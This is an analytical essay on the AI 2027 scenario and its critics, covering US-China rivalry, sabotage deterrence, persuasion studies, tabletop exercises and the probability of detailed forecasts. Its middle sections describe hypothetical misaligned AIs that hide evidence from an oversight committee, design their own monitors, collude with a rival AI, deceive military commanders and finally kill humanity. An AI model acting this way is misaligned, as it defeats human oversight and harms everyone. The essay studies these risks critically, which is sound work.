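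American cyberattacks achieve little against DeepCent's hardened site at a nuclear power plant. The site is easy to find, but bombing it could cause a nuclear accident as well as a war. This is close to the situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about. American officials draw up plans for physical strikes, but Agent-4's defenders dismiss them as too extreme.

Nobody expected the planned strikes on China's AI project to happen, so the committee did not count on them when it voted. If it had, it could have voted to slow down without giving up the lead, because the United States could have slowed China as well.

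Nobody in *AI 2027* uses the threat of sabotage as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. Neither government warns that it will attack if the other automates AI research, and China's request for an arms control treaty in August leads to no inspections. By October, Agent-4 has long passed the point that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line. A supporter of MAIM could fairly say that the scenario shows sabotage without deterrence. A critic could reply that governments would probably behave this way, since they tend to notice such dangers late and consider bombing data centres unthinkable.

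### Compute destruction in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, by the same group, describes a deal in which the two countries deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". Each can destroy the other's AI computing power if it is willing to lose its own. According to Buteau, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the purpose is to stop a country that breaks the agreement from keeping a decisive advantage in computing power.

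The deal addresses several of MAIM's weaknesses. Governments can see where the computing power is and what companies are using it for, so they rely less on spies. A breach of written rules is a clearer red line than a gradual increase in automation. An attack is also more likely to work, because each country places data centres where the other can reach them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes Chinese data centres in Canada, which borders the United States, and American ones in Mongolia, which borders China.

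Friedman objects that vulnerability does not necessarily make anyone safer, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites rather than countries with their own interests. The strikes in the Gulf support his second point. The UAE and Bahrain hosted an American company's data centres, and their banks and businesses suffered when Iran attacked those centres.

A critical post about *AI 2040* argues that the scenario gives plenty of detail on how governments would monitor computing power, but almost none on how they would make decisions together. This gap affects the threat of sabotage as well as the treaty, because if American inspectors thought China was cheating and China disagreed, each government would have to decide alone whether the evidence justified destroying data centres that both economies might by then depend on.

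Hidden chips could also make the treaty's collapse attractive to a cheater. On Alexander's figures, inspectors might miss about 1.5% of chips, too few to win the race quickly while the treaty holds. If both countries destroyed each other's declared data centres, a hidden stock of that size could be a large part of what remained. Its owner would still progress slowly, but would have fewer competitors.

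## How rivalry gives a misaligned system power

A government that can't sabotage a rival's AI project or agree on limits with the rival may try to win by giving its own AI more authority. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned model gains power this way after the committee votes to keep using it. The last two of the six links depend on this step, since in them rivalry gives the model power and the model uses that power against people.

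### From the vote to the takeover

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 has access to the company's messages and knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, so it makes sure that none appears. It offers the committee more efficient data centres, profitable products and, if it can work with the military, a decisive victory over China. The committee gives it more autonomy in all these areas. A monitoring system stays in place, but Agent-5 designed much of it, and Agent-4 is one of the older models that run it.

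In *AI 2027*, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development when China is three months behind. He fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety advocates have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and he agrees. A month earlier, the argument against a pause was that a two-month lead was too short to risk. If officials treat both a narrow lead and a growing lead as reasons to continue, a longer lead would not have made them more cautious.

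By December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which people could have kept control. In early 2028, the Chinese model DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned, works out what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against people. Agent-5 then convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same claim about the United States in Beijing. The commanders accept weapons that operate without human decisions. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and the usual regulations do not apply, and by the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month.

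In 2029, the two governments agree to end the build-up and replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it together. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The two AIs had reached their own agreement before the build-up started, so they gained its factories while only the people feared war.

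### Which steps need a rival

| Step in the racing ending | Without a foreign rival |
|---|---|
| Officials and executives rely on Agent-5's advice | Likely, because the advice is very good |
| Agent-5 runs OpenBrain's research and computers | Likely, because it saves time and money |
| OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public | Likely, for profit |
| Governments waive regulations for robot factories | Possible, but slower |
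| The president refuses a pause treaty | Would not arise, since the United States could pause alone |
| Commanders take people out of military decisions | Unlikely, at least so quickly |
| Factories mass-produce advanced weapons | Unlikely |

Without China, Agent-5 would lack an army and have fewer factories, but it would still have most of its influence by mid-2028, since ordinary commercial adoption explains the first three steps. *AI 2027* suggests that Agent-5 could already attempt a coup in December 2027 but holds back because people could probably still switch it off. Rivalry therefore shortens the time in which people could change their minds and gives Agent-5 a safer way to take power than a coup.

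Refusing the treaty is the step that most clearly depends on the rivalry, though signing it might not have been enough. If the treaty had stopped only the training of new models, Agent-5 would have kept its position at OpenBrain. The treaty would also have had to require an examination of Agent-5 by people or systems it did not control.

### How persuasive the model has to be

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that existing AI systems are more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations.

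The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with that group.

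| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After practising against the AI that beat them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

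The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This fits Agent-5's method, since it can produce arguments for trusting it faster than OpenBrain's safety team can check them.

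When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Officials who consult Agent-5 every day would have less time to forget its arguments, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger about matters in which they had little at stake. A general deciding whether to give up control of weapons has far more to lose and can consult other advisers.

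Agent-5's task may also be easier because the Oversight Committee already wants to beat China and believes that the alignment problem is under control, so Agent-5 only has to get it to act on those beliefs. In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI made people up to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

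### Robots and slow adoption

A system that killed everyone would need robots to run its power stations and chip factories. *AI 2027* notes that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and infers that a robot economy run by superintelligence could double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for today's economy. The comparison is generous, since cars cannot build another car factory, and the mines and steelworks that supply the factory would have to double too.

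The later part of the story needs even faster growth. If output doubled every year, production would rise from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 to a little over two million by early 2030. But in the story, the robot economy has by then filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. The scenario suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, as they do for some plants and insects, but this is much more speculative than the argument from car factories.

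Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect adoption to be far slower. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a capability, building products with it and getting organisations to use them. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists some causes of delay, including the need to reorganise work and deal with regulation. Prospect magazine reported that they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

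The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to buy AI tools. It also argues that only three groups of users matter much to the scenario: AI companies, governments and the military. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

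These figures support the early part of the story, in which officials come to rely on an AI's advice. They are weaker evidence for the later part, because a doctor who consults ChatGPT still decides on the treatment. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry presents more obstacles, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, though it expects superintelligent AI to help overcome them.

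If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary adoption is slow, rivalry matters more to the scenario. Many of the delays they describe come from regulation and caution about safety, and a government that fears defeat can suspend both, as happens in the special economic zones. Fear of China would do much less to shorten physical delays, such as those from opening mines or testing new machines.

### Whether defences could stop the attack

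Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the ending on different grounds in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker benefits from it. In the scenario, cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029, yet people have almost no new protection against disease in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

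Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, rapid detection of infections threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut it about 18-fold, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease. An attacker that knew about the defences could plan around some of them, but Buterin argues that they need not work perfectly, because an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

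His argument depends on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control all local security forces, it must not be able to hack every defence at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they have nothing to fear. He is optimistic about defending against hacking, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. To counter persuasion, he proposes that people, starting with politicians and officials, use AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them.

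The last proposal conflicts with the scenario's main assumption. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo points out that nobody in the racing ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. By the time a smaller company could make a loyal AI, Agent-5 might be using regulation to hold that company back. One commenter added that all the best defensive technology would come from the allied AIs, which could make it badly on purpose.

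Tom Davidson of Forethought was more hopeful. He suggested that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and compare its list with one from human experts, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the company's staff would agree on what a missing idea meant. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the test could work if everyone at OpenBrain took the danger seriously, but in the story the leadership trusts Agent-5.

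The objection about disloyal AI is weaker for simple equipment such as air filters, which can be designed without an aligned superintelligence. A building that had them before 2028 would still have them in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour spreading defences across society over relying on a single point of control. It is unclear whether governments would pay for such defences in advance. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky noted that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in preventive defences.

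The two sides agree on several points. Kokotajlo accepts that events would probably be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. He also shares Buterin's worry about relying on one dominant AI. But he thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose, while Davidson thinks such a gap would matter little if building physical infrastructure takes years.

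Buterin concludes that racing to beat China adds to the danger, because if the leader is far ahead and its AI turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be able to resist it. In most of the formal models, a close rival reduces safety effort before a system exists, but a close rival with a trustworthy AI could help contain the system afterwards.

### Whether two misaligned AIs would cooperate

A second powerful AI protects people only if it does not side with the first. In *AI 2027*, only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing. It could warn Beijing, but it keeps quiet because it also has goals that people would try to stop it from pursuing.

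The two AIs still have different goals, so each has to be sure that the other will keep the agreement. Consensus-1 provides this assurance because it is bound to the agreement and gradually replaces the old AI on each country's computers. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its opponent. This method requires the AIs to know how to build a successor with exactly the goals they choose, which people in the story never learn to do. The misaligned models in the AI Futures Project's three-company story use a cruder method, in which copies of both work together throughout the Chinese company, so neither can easily act alone.

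The bargain between AIs might fail if people offered one of them better terms. A commenter in the discussion of Buterin's essay suggested that people could promise one AI 80% of the universe's resources for help against the others. An equal split between two AIs would give it 50%. On those figures alone, it should accept the human offer if it thinks people are at least 63% as likely to keep their promise as the other AI. With an equal split among three AIs, the threshold falls to 42%.

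Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people could not enforce such a deal, because a superintelligence could betray them once it no longer needed their help. Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much. The rivalry makes an offer even harder, because the US and Chinese governments would each have to suspect their own AI while relying on it for protection against the other.

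## Tabletop exercises and strategy games

Researchers use tabletop exercises to study decisions with no published precedent, such as what a company would do with a useful model that might be plotting against it, or how a president would choose between pausing AI and keeping a lead over China. Players take the roles of governments, companies or AI systems, and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on such exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*.

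### How an exercise runs

Kokotajlo's group runs its exercise with 8 to 14 people over about four hours. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen its weights. A later version starts in January 2028, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Players represent the US government, the leading company's managers and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, settles contested moves and rolls dice when a result is uncertain.

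A dice roll can also determine whether the AI is misaligned. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. The roll gave him a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, though Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

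The other players may not know what kind of AI they are dealing with. Players describe one game in which the Western AI was aligned but kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities. The Western governments assumed it was misaligned and were horrified. The AI's player explained afterwards that the AI had wanted a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

A second game, Intelligence Rising, began in 2018 as a free-form role play. Each turn covered two years, players could try anything, and an expert facilitator narrated the results, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Shahar Avin and colleagues described this version in a 2020 paper. The designers later wrote rules for players' powers, research and random events, which made games more consistent and easier to run. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes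 the present version, in which teams, usually four, play governments and technology companies for four to five hours. No team plays the AI, so the rules and the moderator determine how a dangerous model behaves.

### How often players raced, cooperated or lost control

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. In 2024, its developers drew lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours over four years. Axios reports that they found technology companies generally end up racing, and emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. In the games, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The developers based these lessons on their experience facilitating the games, which is weaker evidence than a record of each game that others could check.

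TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. When human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety research that turn. When the game reached 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone.

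The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times but describes the outcomes only in general terms.

| Exercise | Games | Racing | Cooperation | Sabotage or war | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Over 30 | Most games end with superintelligence | Quick treaties happen quite often, according to Kokotajlo | Always cyberattacks; sometimes an invasion of Taiwan; world war in a few | The AI is sometimes misaligned |
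| Intelligence Rising | 43 by 2024 | General among companies | Companies or governments sometimes put safety first as part of national security | Military action by governments that feel behind, sometimes | Extinction in the Paris game |
| RAND, on rogue AI | 4 | Not part of the game | Not part of the game | A cyberattack opens the game | Part of the script |
| RAND Europe, on cyber misuse | 3 | Not part of the game | Negotiations were too slow | Criminals attack with AI | Not part of the game |

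Some games depart from the *AI 2027* scenario. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned but refused to improve themselves rapidly, because they doubted that they could control the resulting superintelligences. In the scenario, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 without such doubts.

One player described two variants of the AI Futures exercise that differed in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, a worried and competent American government led an international pause, and humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil would not support it for fear of opposing the United States. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it also refused to accept American dominance. The AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and nothing to offer an American side that was ahead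 and unwilling to compromise. American safety tests also missed the AI's desire for power, because they mainly covered flagrant misconduct that the AI would have avoided anyway.

The two games suggest that a treaty depends more on the leader's attitude than on the follower's. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, similarly told Axios that the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. But two games are a small sample, and Kokotajlo thought that the Chinese side could have pushed harder for a deal. In the second game, sabotage also made Taiwan even more important to fight over. After missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, each month of Taiwanese chip production represented a larger share of the remaining computing power.

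### Exercises with officials

Government-facing exercises have better-qualified players, but most of them begin after the decisions in the first four links. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game at the RAND Corporation. In each, 10 to 16 people acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents that no one controlled, and whose motives were unknown, had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computers.

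Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If a misaligned model attacks while two countries are racing, officials already suspect the rival country, and the time they spend responding to it helps the model. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI agents had spread so far. That judgement applies to RAND's scenario, in which the agents had already spread.

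RAND's European branch ran a related game with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's scenario, in which criminals use a government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Officials found it hard to act against a company their own state had funded, because doing so meant admitting a failure, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Then a competitor released an equally capable open model with few safeguards, and the governments lost their leverage over the first company.

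The European game shows two of the pressures in *AI 2027*, although it has no race between states and no misaligned model. Officials who had a stake in the model were reluctant to restrict it, and a less careful rival made restricting it pointless. Players also spent time debating whether the situation was a crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance, much as OpenBrain's committee argues about ambiguous evidence.

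A simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* is closer to the fourth link. Players acting for US government departments received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. Like the October vote, the game combines an ambiguous warning sign with fear of a rival.

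The most relevant games were probably those held in the White House, because their players were closest to making the real decisions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 in which officials from several departments played the roles of the United States and China. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

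### Why the results are weak evidence

The rules settle several of the causal links before play begins. In the April 2027 version of the AI Futures exercise, China is close behind because it has already stolen the American model, so the exercise cannot show whether rivals will be close. The project chose that date because it considers April 2027 the last point in its scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. In Intelligence Rising, the moderator told the Paris players that catastrophe was a matter of time if nobody invested in safety, so a disaster that follows from that rule is not evidence that neglecting safety causes disasters. TIME makes the same criticism of Intelligence Rising, writing that the designers' belief in imminent and dangerous AI is "baked into the game's rules".

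Many players also share the designers' views, or learn them beforehand. Adler, whom the project thanks as a reviewer, agrees with it that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The Montréal listing recommends *AI 2027* as background reading. A group that has just read about a 6–4 vote to keep a suspect model may reproduce it, or avoid it because they know how the story ends. The exercises informed the scenario, and the scenario now influences their players, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence with each round.

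Players in a game don't risk losing a real company, election or war. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people who play online tend to lose interest or answer emails. Low stakes can also make players more or less willing to race than real decision-makers would be. A player might race because extinction in a game is harmless and makes a good story, while a real executive would be afraid. Another might pause because no real shareholders would lose money.

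Facilitators have a lot of influence over a game. TIME reports that the moderators in Paris wanted to convey urgency rather than model the future perfectly. A facilitator who expects races to end badly may unintentionally judge risky moves harshly or give cautious ones little reward. In a well-known military example, organisers steered the result of the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. After the retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack, they refloated the ships and limited what he could do.

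The published record is also incomplete. The AI Futures Project's website gives the number of exercises behind *AI 2027* as "more than a dozen" on one page and about 25 on another. People retell the surprising games but rarely write up the ordinary ones. Even a full count would leave the frequency of outcomes uncertain. If "a few" world wars means three in 30 games, the 95% confidence interval for their frequency under the same rules would run from about 2% to 27%.

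Smith and colleagues argue that games help when the important factors in a problem, and the relationships between them, are not yet understood. They plan to look for trends only after many more runs. Defenders of games do not usually claim that games give probabilities. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. Another player can suggest them. The AIs' refusal to build their successors is a good example, since a lone author might not have thought of it.

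*AI 2027* compares its attempt at prediction to the US military's gaming of a war over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the best-known public game of such a war 24 times for a 2023 report, varying the assumptions between runs. China failed to conquer the island in most runs but succeeded when the United States stayed out. The designers based their estimates of ship and aircraft losses partly on past battles. No such history exists for the behaviour of a misaligned AI, so an AI game has to depend on the judgement of its players or the people who write its rules.

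### A game that would test one link

Researchers could make the human decisions easier to study by changing one thing at a time. To test whether a short lead discourages caution, they could write a two-hour game in which ten people act as OpenBrain's committee. Every group would receive the same evidence about the suspect model, from the noise experiment to the false alarms. Only the lead over China would differ, randomly set at two months for some groups and twelve for others. A third set of groups would have no rival.

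Each player would vote privately, and the group would then discuss and decide whether to keep the model running, how long to delay and how much computing power to spend on safety. The facilitator would follow a script. Nobody would play the AI, because a clever or aggressive player in that role could change the result. People who did not know the size of the lead would score the decisions. The researchers would publish their predictions before the first game and the results of every game afterwards.

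The test would need far more games than anyone has reported for a single design. If 30% of groups with a two-month lead voted to pause and 60% of groups with a twelve-month lead did, researchers would need about 40 groups of each kind, or 800 players for these two leads alone, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They might detect a difference with fewer groups if they also recorded how much computing power each group devotes to safety.

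Players in every group would still have little at stake, so the difference between groups would be more trustworthy than the share that paused in any one group. If groups with longer leads paused more often, that would support Aschenbrenner's hope that a country far ahead would use its advantage for safety, and would be consistent with most of the formal models. If groups with a twelve-month lead were no more willing to pause than groups with a two-month lead, that would fit the president in *AI 2027*, who turns down a treaty because he is winning.

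## How probable a detailed scenario can be

*AI 2027* gives the date of the vote on Agent-4, the result (6–4) and the size of the gap with China (two months). Such details make a story easier to believe than a general warning that companies may ignore signs of danger. But each detail also makes the story less probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen. The chance that events follow *AI 2027* as written is therefore much smaller than the chance of a catastrophe of the same kind.

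### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the conjunction rule and shows that people often break it. In its best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

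Another experiment is closer to the way people read scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. Some estimated the probability of an outcome, and others the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. A separate group of 245 students answered similar questions. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates.

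| Who estimated | Outcome | Alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Soviet invasion of Poland |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1%, with a Californian earthquake that causes it |

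Tversky and Kahneman think that when people estimate the chance of a cause and its effect both happening, they start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, which raises the estimate for the two together. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee.

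The race in *AI 2027* is a detail that can make the scenario more convincing while making it less probable. A reader may doubt that a company would keep using a model it suspects of plotting, but find the decision natural after learning that a Chinese rival is two months behind. Yet a company could also keep the model for profit or out of overconfidence, so it is less probable that the company keeps the model because of China than that it keeps the model for any reason.

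The forecasters have a partial defence. The two groups were different people, and the question about Poland may have reminded one group of a danger the other had overlooked. In that case the mistake was the low estimate for the break alone, and a good scenario would correct it. This defence doesn't apply to the Linda problem, because the same students compared both statements. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

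People make this error less often when the question is about numbers of cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader of *AI 2027* can imagine 100 futures in which a company keeps a suspect model and ask in how many of them China is the reason.

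### Multiplying the links

The argument in these scenarios has six links, from a close rival to a model that uses its power against people. The probability of the whole chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

where each p is the probability of a link given that all the earlier ones have happened. If every link has a probability of 0.7, the chain has a probability of about 0.12. At 0.9 each, it has about 0.53. Someone who finds each step likely should therefore still expect the chain to fail, unless each step is very likely.

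People often estimate the probability of each link in a scenario separately and then multiply, which gives the wrong answer if the links have a common cause. Suppose a scenario has six links, each with a probability of 0.95 if conditions are bad (alignment is hard and governments are hostile) and 0.45 if they are mild. If bad and mild conditions are equally likely, each link has an overall probability of 0.7, but the whole chain has a probability of about 0.37, compared with 0.12 if the links were independent.

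One link can also make another less likely. People can only decide to continue despite warning signs if the model hides its intentions badly enough for them to notice something, but such a model may be less likely to be capable enough to defeat everyone who resists it, as the last link requires. *AI 2027* deals with this by having OpenBrain retrain Agent-4 until the signs disappear, and by making its successor far more capable.

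A catastrophe can also happen in more than one way. If there are five independent routes, each with a probability of 0.12, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵ ≈ 0.47.

A common cause reduces this benefit because the routes then tend to succeed or fail together. The last row of the table assumes that all five routes depend on the bad or mild conditions in the example.

| Assumption | One route | At least one of five |
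|---|---|---|
| Every link 0.7, everything independent | 12% | 47% |
| Every link 0.9, everything independent | 53% | 98% |
| Every link 0.7 on average, with a common cause | 37% | 52% |

In the last row, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost equal to the 50% chance of bad conditions, so whether alignment is hard would matter much more than the details of any route.

These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real estimates. Lifland estimated a 75% chance of a misaligned takeover if the United States races at nearly full speed. A single six-step path would reach 75% only if each step had a probability of about 95%, so the estimate makes more sense as the combined probability of many paths.

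### The multiple-stage fallacy

Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

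Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong. The problem is that a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and should have better than even odds at the fourth. Similarly, a developer that has already cut safety work for fear of a rival is more likely than a randomly chosen developer to dismiss an ambiguous warning.

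People who multiply the probabilities of each step also tend to avoid values such as 0.98, even for steps that are almost certain, and this caution lowers the result further with every step. They may also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. For example, a misaligned model could take over without any committee voting to keep it, if nobody noticed a warning sign.

The multiple-stage fallacy is a mistake in choosing probabilities for the steps, and it doesn't invalidate the conjunction rule. A believer in a scenario can make the opposite mistake, giving every step a probability close to 1 because each event seems to follow naturally from the last. One check is to estimate the probability of the outcome directly and also by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the direct estimate is 50% and the product is 5%, either the person has left out some routes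 to the outcome or a vivid story has inflated the direct estimate.

### The likeliest path and the likeliest kind of path

Tversky and Kahneman used a die with four green faces and two red ones in another experiment, and the same die helps explain what a "best guess" scenario is. The most likely exact sequence of 20 rolls is 20 greens, because green is the most likely result of each roll, but that sequence has only a 0.03% chance of occurring. The chance of getting between 11 and 16 greens, in some order nobody could have predicted, is 85%.

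A writer who chooses the most likely event at every step produces something like the sequence of 20 greens. The story is more probable than any other equally detailed one, but smoother than real events will be, because something unlikely usually happens along the way.

Dates cause a similar confusion. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept 2027, which Kokotajlo still considered the most likely single year. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

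Incidental details make the exact story much less likely. If the six links together have a 12% chance, and the story adds five details with a 50% chance each, such as the month of a theft or the result of a vote, the exact story has a chance of about 0.4%. Using the 0.4% to dismiss the danger is a mistake, because those five details don't matter to the outcome. A 7–3 vote to continue, for example, would have led to the same disaster. Giving the exact story a 12% chance is also a mistake, because it leaves the details out of the calculation.

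### Criticism of the method

The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027*'s forecasts came from the blogger titotal in June 2025. It concerned the model behind the dates, which extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. In one version, the length of task doubles at a steady rate. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

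10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

With T = 5, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. Even an unlimited number would take no more than 50 months, so AI would be able to complete tasks of any length by a fixed date. The starting point also matters much less than it would at a steady rate. Starting from tasks a thousand times shorter would add ten doublings and delay the result by only 11 months, compared with 50 at a steady rate.

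titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve, although it largely determined the answer. A graph that the authors had shared also did not match their model, and they later acknowledged the error. In December 2025, they published a new model, which has an explicit setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. The timeline forecast had not been unanimous either. The company FutureSearch co-wrote it for *AI 2027* but gave less probability to an early date than Kokotajlo's group did.

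HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent sceptic of current AI, rejected the whole scenario as fiction. A comment on titotal's critique notes that the team had sent Marcus the full draft, including the background research. Calling a scenario fiction is fair, but it doesn't identify a step that would fail. HotNews.ro also quotes a more specific objection from Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report. He thinks AI would need many more practical skills for the scenario to happen, and that enormous real-world inertia will delay complete social change.

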